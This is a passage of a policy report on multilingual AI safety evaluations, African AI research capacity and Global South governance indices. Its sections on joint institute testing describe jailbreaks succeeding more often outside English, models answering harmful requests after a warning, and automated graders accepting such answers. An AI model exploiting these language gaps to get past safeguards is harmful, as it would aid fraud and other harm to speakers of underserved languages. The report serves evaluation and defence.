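The institutes translated the prompts partly by machine and partly by hand, and native speakers checked the results. This gave them more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models, and a third model graded whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human graders then judged the same answers, and their verdict counted wherever they disagreed with the third model.

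Kenya's institute graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in the three joint exercises the institutes have published. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from grading answers to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. Canada's institute graded Farsi, Telugu and Cantonese because it had staff who spoke them. No institute from Iran, India or Hong Kong took part.

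### Results by language

On average across languages, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, within about 10 to 15%. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

| Language | Compared with English | Automated and human grades differ |
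|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Attacks succeeded in 63.7% of cases against 26.3% for one model, and 33% against 23% for the other | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Inconsistent; one model gave over 75% of its answers in English | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Slightly weaker safeguards | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 answers unacceptable only in Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point apart overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on attacks | 8.3% |
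| Korean | 98 attacks succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | More invented or off-topic answers | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | No clear difference, on a smaller set without attacks | 5% or less |
| Malay | Answers sometimes drifted into a similar language | 5% or less |

Weak safeguards outside English are also a problem for rich countries with plenty of text online, such as Japan and South Korea. English did not always score highest. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the top language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

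In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. Vij and colleagues keep the results anonymous, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between the models can't find out which one to avoid.

Some of the good scores are also misleading. A model that misunderstands a harmful request can't do much to help with it, and the Telugu grader often marked answers as harmless because they were irrelevant. The French graders saw this too. In one case a model passed only because it had garbled the text it was supposed to decode. In a language that models handle badly, the score therefore reflects both safety and incompetence, and a more fluent model could score worse.

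Rating answers only as acceptable or unacceptable also hides differences in quality. When a prompt raised the idea of denying girls an education, the English and Farsi answers both counted as acceptable, even though the English one condemned the idea strongly and the Farsi one disagreed only mildly, saying that girls could benefit from schooling.

### Can a model do the grading?

Testers want automated grading because people who can judge answers in several languages are scarce and expensive, as *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out. The joint exercise suggests that automated grading isn't yet good enough. In six of the ten languages, the automated grader differed from the humans in more than 5% of cases.

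In the Japanese tests, the automated grader accepted many answers that human graders had rejected, but never rejected one they had accepted. The humans rejected 81 of one model's 400 answers, and the automated grader accepted 40 of those. For the other model, the humans rejected 30 answers and the automated grader accepted 19 of them. Anyone relying on the automated grader alone would have missed about half or more of each model's bad answers in Japanese, even though its overall rate of disagreement with the humans was fairly low.

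When human and automated graders disagreed, it was usually because an answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway. The automated grader tended to accept the warning as sufficient. In French, the two agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but disagreed more often on what counted as a refusal.

Even these figures may overstate the automated grader's reliability, because the humans could see its verdict before giving their own, which might partly explain the low disagreement in Kiswahili. The human grades have problems too. Farsi and Telugu each had only one human grader. South Korea used four reviewers, who sometimes disagreed sharply and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The testers also ran the tests only once in each language, so a difference of two or three points between languages means very little.

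### Why safeguards weaken outside English

A low-resource language is one with little machine-readable text, however many people speak it. Farsi and Telugu each have tens of millions of speakers but still count as low-resource. Models learn languages from text, and English dominates the text developers train them on. *Better to Ask in English* (2023) reports that English made up nearly 90% of the training text for Llama 2, a Meta model from that year. Even French, which has more text available than most languages, accounts for only 4.3% of the pages in a recent edition of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web.

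Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse harmful requests. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models on a benchmark called XSafety and found that this training only partly carried over to other languages. The gap between English and other languages was especially large for requests that mention no violence but that a sensible person would recognise as physically dangerous.

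*Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) cites experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, who trained models in English to be less biased and less toxic. The effect partly carried over to other languages, but how much depended on the amount of text in each language the model had originally learned from, and the training often made the models' writing worse. Languages with the least text therefore probably benefit least from safety work in English.

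A translated test can miss local dangers because it was written about dangers somewhere else. One of the Telugu prompts was a question about whether a named pupil at a Japanese high school was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. This is a sensible privacy test in Tokyo, but in Hyderabad a question about a pupil's caste or religion would probably be more revealing. None of the collections that the prompts came from were written with Hyderabad in mind. Another problem is that the Telugu version was translated from an English translation of the Japanese.

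Translation can also make it unclear which country's law applies. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was written as if T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* were still under copyright, though it had been free to use in Canada since 2016.

Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by writing tests locally. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* does this for Mandarin as it is used in Taiwan. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Singapore's media regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a "red teaming" challenge in late 2024 across several languages and cultures in Asia and the Pacific. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, so participants can look for the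 insults and stereotypes they know from home. The results are harder to compare across countries than answers to a fixed list of prompts, so the two methods work best together.

### A scam in Kiswahili

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI combines these problems in a one-sentence hypothetical example of a scam in East Africa that uses AI, mobile money and a local language. Such a scam could plausibly get past a safety test.

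Mobile money lets people hold and send funds from an ordinary phone, without a bank account. A safety test written in California would more likely involve a fake bank email than a fake mobile money message. The model might refuse to write the email but still write a short scam message about a payment in Kiswahili, because its safety training contained few such messages and little Kiswahili. Translating the test wouldn't help, because it would still involve an email from a bank that the intended victim doesn't use. An automated grader might also accept the scam message because it reads like a polite note about a payment.

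Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a later joint exercise on AI agents in 2025. This is a good argument for having local testers help write the test, because testers who only grade answers can't add missing questions.

### How much research there is, and how old

Surveys suggest that the joint exercise is unusual. In 2025, Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language-model safety. According to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, they found that even widely used languages other than English get very little attention, that the gap is growing, and that papers often document their language coverage poorly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites another count from 2025, in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

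Even research that covers other languages tends not to treat African languages separately. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticizes earlier reviews for putting them in a general "low-resource" category. A model's safety results in Kiswahili, an official language in several countries, are evidence about its safety in Tigrinya only if the model behaves similarly in both.

In July 2026, the UN Panel's members concluded from recent studies that gaps in performance between dominant and underrepresented languages "persist and are not narrowing". For therapy, they found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. These gaps remain even though newer models are much more capable, presumably in Kiswahili too, than Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which date from 2024.

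Those findings concern how well models perform, not how safely they behave. The UN Panel's evidence on safety is older than its wording suggests. Its report says that models "currently" produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages. It cites *All Languages Matter*, which first appeared in October 2023, and a 2025 study by Nigatu and colleagues on machine translation in health care. The claim may well still be true, but these studies can't show that it holds for the models of 2026.

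Whether the gap between languages has narrowed also depends on how it is measured. Suppose an old model gave bad answers to 20% of prompts in English and 40% in Kiswahili, while its successor gives bad answers to 5% and 10%. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5, which is a real improvement, but the rate of bad answers is still twice as high in Kiswahili. And if some of the old model's answers in Kiswahili were safe only because it could not interpret the prompts, a more fluent successor could become more dangerous in Kiswahili while improving in English.

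The reply is plausible for general ability but largely untested for safety. An institute could test it with fairly little effort by running the public prompts from the joint exercise again on current models. Developers may have trained newer models on those prompts, so the testers would also need some new prompts.

### Jobs, clinics and classrooms

Evidence on AI's effects is similarly uneven. Employment research relies heavily on formal payrolls, and its main findings about developing countries concern exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could do. The UN Panel's members cite International Monetary Fund research that found lower exposure in emerging and developing economies. They also cite a study of Latin America by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, in which the exposed workers were mostly urban, educated and formally employed. The members warn that policy based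 on the existing evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

Low estimates of exposure may partly reflect the limits of what researchers can measure. If a man who writes letters for people outside a government office loses customers to a chatbot, he earns less but still counts as employed, so a study of job losses would find no effect on him. Gains are just as easy to miss, since a market trader who sets better prices with a chatbot's help does not appear in productivity statistics. Surveys that track informal workers' earnings and hours could detect both the losses and the gains.

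Health research covers more of the world. The UN Panel's report describes an AI tool that helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, within a care network that could treat those who needed it. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to a tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found better outcomes with similar support in English. These results don't support a general conclusion, because the Rwandan study reported how health workers felt about the tool, and the Kenyan studies were conducted in the language in which models perform best.

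Machine translation has made dangerous errors in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. It has translated "smallpox" as "syphilis", and "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in text telling patients what they had received intravenously.

When good studies are scarce, an assessment is more likely to cite weak ones. The UN Panel's members report that a health assistant in one country's national app made the right diagnosis in 93% of cases, against 85% for a foreign competitor. They cite a trade magazine article about a product from Sber, the group where the Panel's Russian member works. The figure may be right, but the Panel probably would not have needed it if it had a dozen independent trials to choose from.

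In education, the most informative study in the UN Panel's report is an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students given an ordinary chatbot improved their results in practice exercises by 48% but did worse than other students when tested later. A version that gave hints raised practice results by 127% and reduced the later harm. The report's figures on what students expect from AI come from seven European countries. A quarter of the world's population is still offline, and a school where 50 children share a teacher and nobody has a laptop can learn little from the experiment or these figures.

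### What a review can add

The Safety Report and the UN Panel both rely on research done by others. If no one has studied Kiswahili speakers who lost money to AI fraud, the Panel would have little evidence to cite about them even if all 40 of its members were Kenyan.

Members from the Global South might improve the search for evidence. *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review of research on multilingual models, used only literature in English and acknowledges that this may have left out work on the languages it was concerned with. A member from Dakar or São Paulo could know of a government survey in French or Portuguese that an English-only search would miss.

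Members can also bring their own research. The UN Panel's report says that more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations needed to be included in AI systems, an estimate from a study co-written by Anna Korhonen, a Finnish member. It also cites work by Tuka Alhanai on African languages and by Bilal Mateen on clinics in Kenya. The choice of members therefore affects which studies the report cites, though it doesn't increase the number that exist.

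Adan and colleagues searched for African projects that evaluated AI between late 2022 and the end of 2025. From more than 200 possible sources, they found 12 projects that met their criteria, four of them led from outside Africa. Their criteria were fairly strict and their search could only find documented work, but the list is still short enough for a panel member to read everything on it in a week or two.

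The shortage can also mislead readers. An assessment gives the most space and the firmest conclusions to subjects with many studies, so a government may take a short, cautious paragraph about its own region as a sign of low risk. The UN Panel's members guard against this by saying where the evidence is concentrated and by listing gaps at the end of their report. That list covers labour markets, the environment and the supply chain, but not the shortage of safety tests in other languages, which the report discusses earlier.

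Studies to fill the listed gaps still need funding. Governments could provide it through their safety institutes, for example by paying for a second Telugu grader or for tests of current models in Bengali. The UN Panel relies on donations for its own work and cannot fund such studies.

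## African AI researchers and the obstacles to taking part

Money for safety tests in Kiswahili would achieve little without researchers to run them. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Kampala, is one of only three UN Panel members who clearly work in Africa. A Makerere student who hopes to follow her will need computing power, access to models, a salary, readers for her papers and people in the field who know of her. All of these are hard to get, though some of the figures people quote about them are much less reliable than others.

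### Internet, electricity and the 5% figure

The difficulties begin during researchers' training. In *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), a survey in several countries, more than a third of respondents named unreliable or expensive internet as a significant barrier to studying AI. Some also mentioned unstable electricity and old devices.

Lack of compute is another obstacle. A widely cited figure is that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs. It comes from Tsado and Lee (2024), *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*, a guest post on the website of the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The post examined compute use among 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that Lee founded. One percent had graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, in their offices, and another 4% paid for GPUs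 in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with limits on use.

The 5% figure describes what Zindi's users had, and nobody measured what they needed. A beginner practising on small datasets may be fine with a laptop, while most of the 4% who paid could afford only about $1,000 a month, which may have been too little. The post doesn't give a date for the data or the number of researchers among the 11,000.

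Later writers dropped these details. UNDP's *Bending the AI arc towards equity* refers to 5% of "AI innovators", and *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) to 5% of Africa's "AI research community". Tsado and Lee also wrote that African innovators may have to wait "up to six days" between changes to a model, compared with 30 minutes in rich countries. The 2025 paper leaves out "may" and "up to" and says that African researchers face a six-day wait.

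The gap in access to computing is probably large, but poor access is common among academics in general. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The typical respondent could still use about four GPUs at a time, while the typical Zindi user had none. The comparison is imprecise because the survey covered academics, while the Zindi figure covers anyone who joined the data science network.

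### Where the chips are

The location of AI data centres is better measured. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examined nine cloud companies that hold about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres). The 132 regions with AI chips were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the infrastructure to train models. ITPro adds that South Africa was the only African country with any, and Brazil the only one in South America. The NZ Herald gives 32 countries for what appears to be the same research.

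This count leaves out university machines, private clusters and smaller local companies. It also can't show whether a researcher in Kampala can get compute, because she can rent a chip in Johannesburg or Frankfurt over the internet. She will pay in dollars, though, and may not be legally allowed to send hospital records abroad.

The number of ordinary data centres in a country is an even poorer guide to its AI research. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports 19 in Kenya, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt, but finds that access to GPUs remains very limited outside the main technology hubs.

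TechRepublic's *Global Divide* describes a $500 million project, led by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, to build five data centres in Africa, which will bring more chips to the continent. But Adan and colleagues checked in December 2025 and found no documented programme that gave researchers access to the computers of Masiyiwa's company, Cassava Technologies. African universities will benefit from the chips only if someone reserves computing time for them or pays for it.

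Tsado and Lee argue that donors should buy chips and install them in Africa. By their estimate, $1 million in cloud credits would support 10 start-ups for two years, while the same money spent on local chips would support 15 for at least five years, with twice the daily use. Their prices are rough, since one example implies about $17 an hour for an Nvidia A100, a common training chip, and another implies about $33. Tsado's organisation, Alliance4ai, has also worked on plans for such installations, so donors would want an independent estimate first. But African engineers would also learn to run the local chips, a benefit not included in the price.

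### How much research needs a lot of compute?

Almost no university in the world can afford to train a frontier model, but the research that an assessment most needs from Africa often costs much less. Six of the projects that Adan and colleagues studied show how researchers manage.

| Project | Led by | Result | Where the compute came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition study | Sunbird AI, Uganda | Tests of how much recorded speech a system needs in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | A Hewlett Foundation grant |
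| InkubaLM | Lelapa AI, South Africa | A small language model for five African languages | Eight GPUs through free Microsoft credits |
| SAfriSenti | South African universities | Over 115,000 tweets in five languages, labelled by sentiment | University computers and paid cloud services, with no grant |
| AfroBench | Masakhane, an African research network | A benchmark covering 64 African languages | Credits from Google and OpenAI |
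| IrokoBench | Masakhane | Three tests that people translated into 17 African languages | Five separate grants and credit schemes |
| Uhura | Masakhane | Two English tests that people translated into six African languages | Free OpenAI credits |

Sunbird's study took about 20 hours of GPU time, which would cost less than $700 even at $33 an hour. But these teams lack continuous support. Grants end, credits run out, and a team that wants to test the next model has to apply again. SAfriSenti had no grant and depended on volunteers to label the tweets, which limited its size.

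Researchers in Barcelona tested whether an AI system for fetal ultrasound would work in Africa, using scans from hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. Hardware was clearly not the obstacle to a larger African role, because the Barcelona team ran the whole study on a single consumer graphics card. The paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images, but not with any of the design or analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the study.

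### Testing other people's models

Researchers need the owner's cooperation to find out whether a closed model is safe in Yoruba. The Uhura team tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, so it could see the models' answers but not their internal workings. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team chose the tests and published the results, but either company could have ended the team's access.

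Adan and colleagues also checked the published terms of the schemes that these projects used. None renews automatically, and none of the commercial schemes publishes its rules on what researchers may publish. They worry that people who depend on a company for access will avoid findings that could make them lose it. This is plausible, but they don't document a case among the twelve projects. None of the projects documents access to a model before its release, so their evidence came too late to affect the decision to release it.

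Cost is another obstacle. Companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and models tend to break African languages into more tokens than English. The same test therefore costs more in Kiswahili, and Kenyan researchers pay even more when the shilling falls against the dollar. Researchers can test models with open weights without the owner's permission, but running the largest ones takes several expensive chips.

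### Papers, conferences and visas

Young researchers also have to become known, which in machine learning happens largely at conferences, where they find co-authors, referees and employers. When NeurIPS met in Montreal in 2018 and in Vancouver in 2019, Canada refused or delayed visas for many African researchers, including some who were due to present their work.

Such cases show that visa refusals are a real obstacle, but they don't give a refusal rate for African AI researchers. Calculating one would require the number who applied, and the rate would still leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal or couldn't pay the fee. Late decisions also exclude researchers when the visa arrives after the conference. ICLR, another leading conference, met in Kigali in 2023, so African participants didn't need a Canadian or American visa, though they still had to pay air fare.

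Publishing in English adds work for researchers who studied in French, Portuguese or Arabic. This might help explain why no UN Panel member clearly works in French-speaking Africa, but so few members work anywhere in Africa that their absence from these countries could easily be chance.

Papers on African subjects probably also attract fewer citations. Fewer researchers are likely to cite a paper on speech recognition in Kikuyu than one on English, however good it is. Credit for work on African subjects can also go to researchers outside Africa. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google Research tested medical models on herbal remedies from ten African countries, using published literature, and Adan and colleagues found no author on the study with an African affiliation.

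These obstacles matter more when an assessment recruits experts. Uganda has no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, so a researcher in Kampala can't ask her government to put her forward. The UN Panel's open call let her apply directly, but it required "outstanding expertise", which reviewers presumably judge by papers, citations and prizes. A lack of compute earlier in her career could therefore keep her off the Panel, even though serving on it takes little compute.

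Some people without a strong citation record could still do the work of an assessment. Kenyan researchers, including staff at the technology company Qhala, used only public documents to criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. They argued that it relied too much on expert opinion, neglected tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. Assessment authors mostly do this kind of work, judging whether evidence supports a claim. Selectors who read a sample of it could find candidates they would miss by counting citations.

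### What the UN Panel offers its members

Members of the UN Panel are unpaid, although the UN General Assembly required candidates to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. The Assembly encouraged donors to offer travel support to "representatives and stakeholders of developing countries". Its resolution covers both the Panel and the yearly dialogue between governments, so the phrase could include Panel members, but it doesn't guarantee them support. The climate panel, by comparison, has long had a fund for its developing-country authors' travel.

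The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI share only three drafting assistants, and the panel lists no assistants for individual members. A lecturer with several hundred undergraduates and no research group has to check the literature on a disputed claim at night, while a professor at Princeton can ask a doctoral student to do it.

Most of the Panel's meetings took place online, which saves the cost of visas and fares, but someone with an unreliable connection can miss part of the discussion. The members met in person in Madrid. Ugandans and South Africans, unlike Canadians, need a visa to attend a meeting there.

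Lack of time is the easiest of these problems to solve with money. If the Panel takes up a fifth of a member's working week and her university spends $40,000 a year on her post, paying someone else to teach her classes would cost $8,000 a year, or $72,000 for the nine members who clearly work in the Global South. These figures are invented, but the real cost is unlikely to be many times higher. The money would directly help members take part in the drafting, and the amount is small compared with the price of a GPU cluster.

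### Masakhane and the Deep Learning Indaba

African researchers have built their own networks partly to get around these obstacles. Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 as an online group working on translation for African languages. Wilhelmina Nekoto, Vukosi Marivate (a UN Panel member) and many others described its method in a 2020 paper.

Few people are both fluent in a given African language and trained in machine learning, so Masakhane let anyone join and divided up the work. Some members found or translated texts, while others used a shared program to train translation models small enough to run on free Google Colab. Native speakers then judged the translations, and experienced members helped beginners in regular online meetings. The group produced benchmarks for more than 30 languages, with human evaluation for about a third of them. People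 without formal training became co-authors.

The method produced a lot of research for very little money and gave speakers a say in what counted as a good translation. Its main weakness was that, for many of the languages, the largest available collection of text was religious, so a model could learn to translate scripture and still fail on a clinic leaflet. The method also relies on unpaid work, which is easier for a student supported by family than for someone who has to earn a living.

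AfroBench, IrokoBench and Uhura came later and test more than translation. By then, free tools were no longer enough for what the network wanted to do. Volunteers can translate a test, but running it on dozens of models requires credits from the companies that make some of them. Many of AfroBench's tasks were first written in English, so a low score may partly reflect a poorly suited test. The AfroBench team made a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, so that other researchers could afford to run it.

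The Deep Learning Indaba is a yearly week of teaching and research talks. It started in Johannesburg in 2017 and has since met in countries including Kenya, Tunisia, Ghana, Senegal and Rwanda. Local organisers also hold smaller events, called IndabaX, in many countries. The Indaba mainly trains people and helps them make contacts. For a student in Kampala, it may be the first chance to show her work to someone who could later recommend her.

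The Indaba lasts one week a year, so it can't replace a supervisor or a job. It also depends on sponsors, including large technology companies, which could withdraw in a bad year. One side effect of its success is that students who do well there become more attractive to universities and employers abroad.

### AI safety programmes in Kenya and South Africa

Language research has a longer history in Africa than research on the risks of advanced AI. Kenya's AI safety institute is the continent's most established public body working on those risks. According to Adan and colleagues, it has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of dedicated compute.

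In the July 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Automated graders disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model, and in most risk categories they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice bad grading in Kiswahili, but they had no documented power to change the grader and rerun the tests.

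Poverty doesn't fully explain this division of labour. There is no record of Canada running models in these exercises either, and the reports don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Kenya could reasonably start with the fraud tasks it wrote.

Outside government, the ILINA Program in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town train people who want to work on AI risk. Courses and fellowships are fairly cheap, and they can give someone far from London or San Francisco a first project and a mentor, but not a career. If most jobs in the field are in those two cities, some of the people trained by a good programme in Nairobi will leave Kenya to find work.

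South Africa has a stronger base in universities and companies. Two researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg co-wrote the study of African evaluation projects, and one of them, Benjamin Rosman, helped found the Indaba. The study used public documents and required no access to a model. Research on how to test and govern AI may therefore be a more realistic speciality for African groups, at least at first, than research on the internal workings of frontier models.

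### India and Brazil

India and Brazil have fewer of these problems. Brazil has AI chips in a public cloud on its own territory and has pledged $4 billion for AI, according to TechRepublic, while India subsidises infrastructure. UN Panel members Balaraman Ravindran and Teresa Ludermir built their careers at universities in their home countries before their appointment, whereas half of the African members work in Europe or North America.

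The comparison has limits. The World Bank reports that middle-income countries other than China and India, a group that includes Brazil, held 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers in June 2025. India has many AI researchers, but its main difficulty is that it has dozens of widely spoken languages to cover and wasn't a member of the network that ran the joint tests, so other countries' institutes tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian one. Membership might have allowed India to take part, but more compute would not have.

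### Researchers who emigrate

Rita Orji, one of the UN Panel's African members, grew up in a Nigerian town without electricity or piped water. She had never used a computer when she began a computer science degree at Nnamdi Azikiwe University. She went on to earn a master's degree in Türkiye and a doctorate in Canada, where she now holds a research chair at Dalhousie University. Much of her research is about technology for underserved people and how culture changes its effects.

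Orji's career could support either view of emigration. In Canada she had scholarships, a laboratory and time, without which she might never have met the UN's standard. She also adds to the panel's knowledge of Nigeria. But if leaving Nigeria is the surest way for a Nigerian to reach an international panel, her seat is also evidence of what Nigerian universities lack.

African researchers who have emigrated can add to the number of Africans on a panel without necessarily adding to the research done in Africa. Orji's doctoral students add to Canada's research capacity first. Papers are usually counted under the country of the author's employer, so her publications also raise Canada's total. The January 2025 Safety Report, published by the UK government, describes the United States as the top destination for AI talent, which suggests that it gains from emigrant researchers in the same way on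 a large scale.

How much a country loses when researchers emigrate depends on what they do after they leave. Tegawendé Bissyandé of the University of Luxembourg, for example, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso that could train more researchers than one professor who had stayed. A panel could ask candidates whether they supervise students or run projects in the country they are listed under.

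Money affects the decision to leave as much as equipment does. UNDP puts 2023 investment in AI companies and projects at $67.2 billion in the United States, $15 million in Kenya and $2.9 million in Nigeria. These figures don't measure academic salaries, but they give an idea of how many jobs outside academia a researcher could find without moving. The UN Panel's report suggests regional AI residencies and doctorates shared between leading universities and partner universities elsewhere. Both would let a student in Kampala use a foreign laboratory without giving up her place at home, though she would still need a paid post in Uganda afterwards.

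## Indices and evidence reviews produced in the Global South and China

Comparing how countries govern AI doesn't require GPUs or access to unreleased models, so a group in Cape Town or Santiago can do it as well as one in California. Research groups in South Africa, Chile and China each publish an index that scores countries. These indices can give the same country very different results, mostly because they measure different things.

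### Three indices

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) is the largest of these. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries on what their governments do to protect people from the harms of AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African organisation, released this second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026 (Financial Nigeria, *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*). Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry provided the main grant, and the Canadian government and the Inter-American Development Bank added smaller sums.

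More than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators took part. Local researchers looked for laws, strategies, government programmes and civil society projects from November 2023 to September 2025. They read documents in the original languages and had to support every answer with a public source. Reviewers at three levels then checked their work.

The average score was about 35 out of 100. Norway came first with 75 and South Sudan last with 4. Brazil, in 11th place, was the highest outside Europe, and Nigeria, in 38th, was the highest in Africa. Developing countries have written many new AI policies since the first edition in 2024, but 78% of their rules on the topics GIRAI examines are voluntary, compared with 42% in rich countries. Where developing countries had a policy on a topic, the researchers found evidence that the government was carrying it out in only 45% of cases. (GIRAI counts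 China as a developing country.)

The Latin American AI Index (ILIA) covers 19 countries. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, prepare it with support from the EU–LAC Digital Alliance, an EU-backed project. According to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025), it has more than 100 sub-indicators in three groups: enabling factors; research, development and adoption; and governance. It therefore mainly measures countries' readiness for AI and their use of it. The 2025 edition found that the region accounts for 14% of global visits to AI websites, more than its share of the world's internet users.

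The regional average for data in ILIA rose from 35.7 to 47.73 points, but 15 of the 19 countries still scored below 50 for the availability of data. Chile led with 66, followed by Mexico with 56.33. Six countries had added AI to the school curriculum.

The latest edition of the third index is *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel, produces the index with colleagues at four Beijing organisations, including a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Academy is a state institution, so public money probably pays for much of the work.

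AGILE's first edition compared 14 countries on 39 measures. China scored 68.5 and came second, slightly behind the United States, according to Zawya's *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*. Zeng described the design as "matching governance with development" in Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China’s strength in AI governance*. This is sensible, since a country with a large AI industry presumably needs more governance than one that only imports AI. But the first edition also reported each country's share of research papers on AI governance, a measure that favours large countries. China's share in 2021 was 23.1%, the largest of the 14.

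### How South Africa got 29.68 points

GIRAI publishes enough detail for anyone to recalculate a score. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses 38 indicators. Seventeen are policy topics, such as children's rights or the public procurement of AI, and a country can earn up to 22 points on each.

GIRAI gives up to 16 of those points for laws, strategies and other official documents, which its methodology calls frameworks. A framework can earn up to 12 points for its type (a guideline gets 7 and a draft gets 1) and up to 4 for covering all sectors, consulting the public, providing for implementation (through a budget or a responsible body, for example) and dealing with the topic fully. If a country has two frameworks on a topic, GIRAI averages their scores. The last 6 points are for government initiatives, with 2 points for each of up to three initiatives.

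The researchers convert the results to a scale of 0 to 100 and average them into a score for AI policy. They do the same for civil society activity and for "enabling conditions", a set of 15 indicators taken from outside sources such as the World Bank and covering general matters such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and the affordability of phones. AI policy makes up 60% of the total, civil society activity 10% and enabling conditions 30%. A country then loses between 4% and 10% of its score if the researchers find credible evidence that its government has misused AI, for example for mass surveillance.

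| | Weight | South Africa | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 60% | 10.81 | 50.90 | 51.08 |
| Civil society | 10% | 43.73 | 33.27 | 48.05 |
| Enabling conditions | 30% | 62.72 | 48.51 | 72.99 |
| Weighted total | | 29.68 | 48.42 | 57.35 |
| Deduction for misuse | | none | 10% | 7% |
| **Final score** | | **29.68** | **43.58** | **53.34** |
| Rank | | 77 | 42 | 27 |
| Score with equal weights | | 39.09 | 39.80 | 53.36 |

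South Africa scores 6.49 points for AI policy (60% of 10.81), 4.37 for civil society and 18.82 for enabling conditions. Nearly two thirds of its score comes from general features of the country, most of which have little to do with AI. Kosovo scores 18.59 with no points for AI policy.

With GIRAI's weights, China is almost 14 points ahead of South Africa, but if the index's three parts counted equally, the gap would be less than one point. The GIRAI team based the weights on an exercise for the first edition, in which its own members divided 100 points among the parts. When Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the rankings with other reasonable methods, South Africa's place ranged from 48th to 79th and China's from 40th to 72nd. Rankings near the top and bottom varied much less.

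The share of electricity from low-carbon sources counts for 3% of the total, the same as a country's whole record on AI transparency. Leaving out the electricity indicator changes the rankings more than leaving out any other. The indicator probably hurts South Africa, which burns a lot of coal and does worst in the part of the index that covers ethics and sustainability.

### Why China is second in one index and 42nd in another

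China and the United States have almost the same AI policy score in the table, but China ranks 15 places lower because of its lower scores for civil society and enabling conditions and its larger deduction for misuse. The enabling conditions include measures of democracy, labour rights and access to public information, on which a one-party state will score badly however carefully it regulates AI.

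Adeleke and colleagues describe Stanford's AI Index as tracking research, development, adoption, investment and impact. On these measures, China reportedly leads in research and the United States in top models. A new Chinese model can improve China's standing on the AI Index but does not raise its GIRAI score unless the government also adopts new rules. The two results are compatible because a country can be very good at building AI while giving people only mediocre protection from it.

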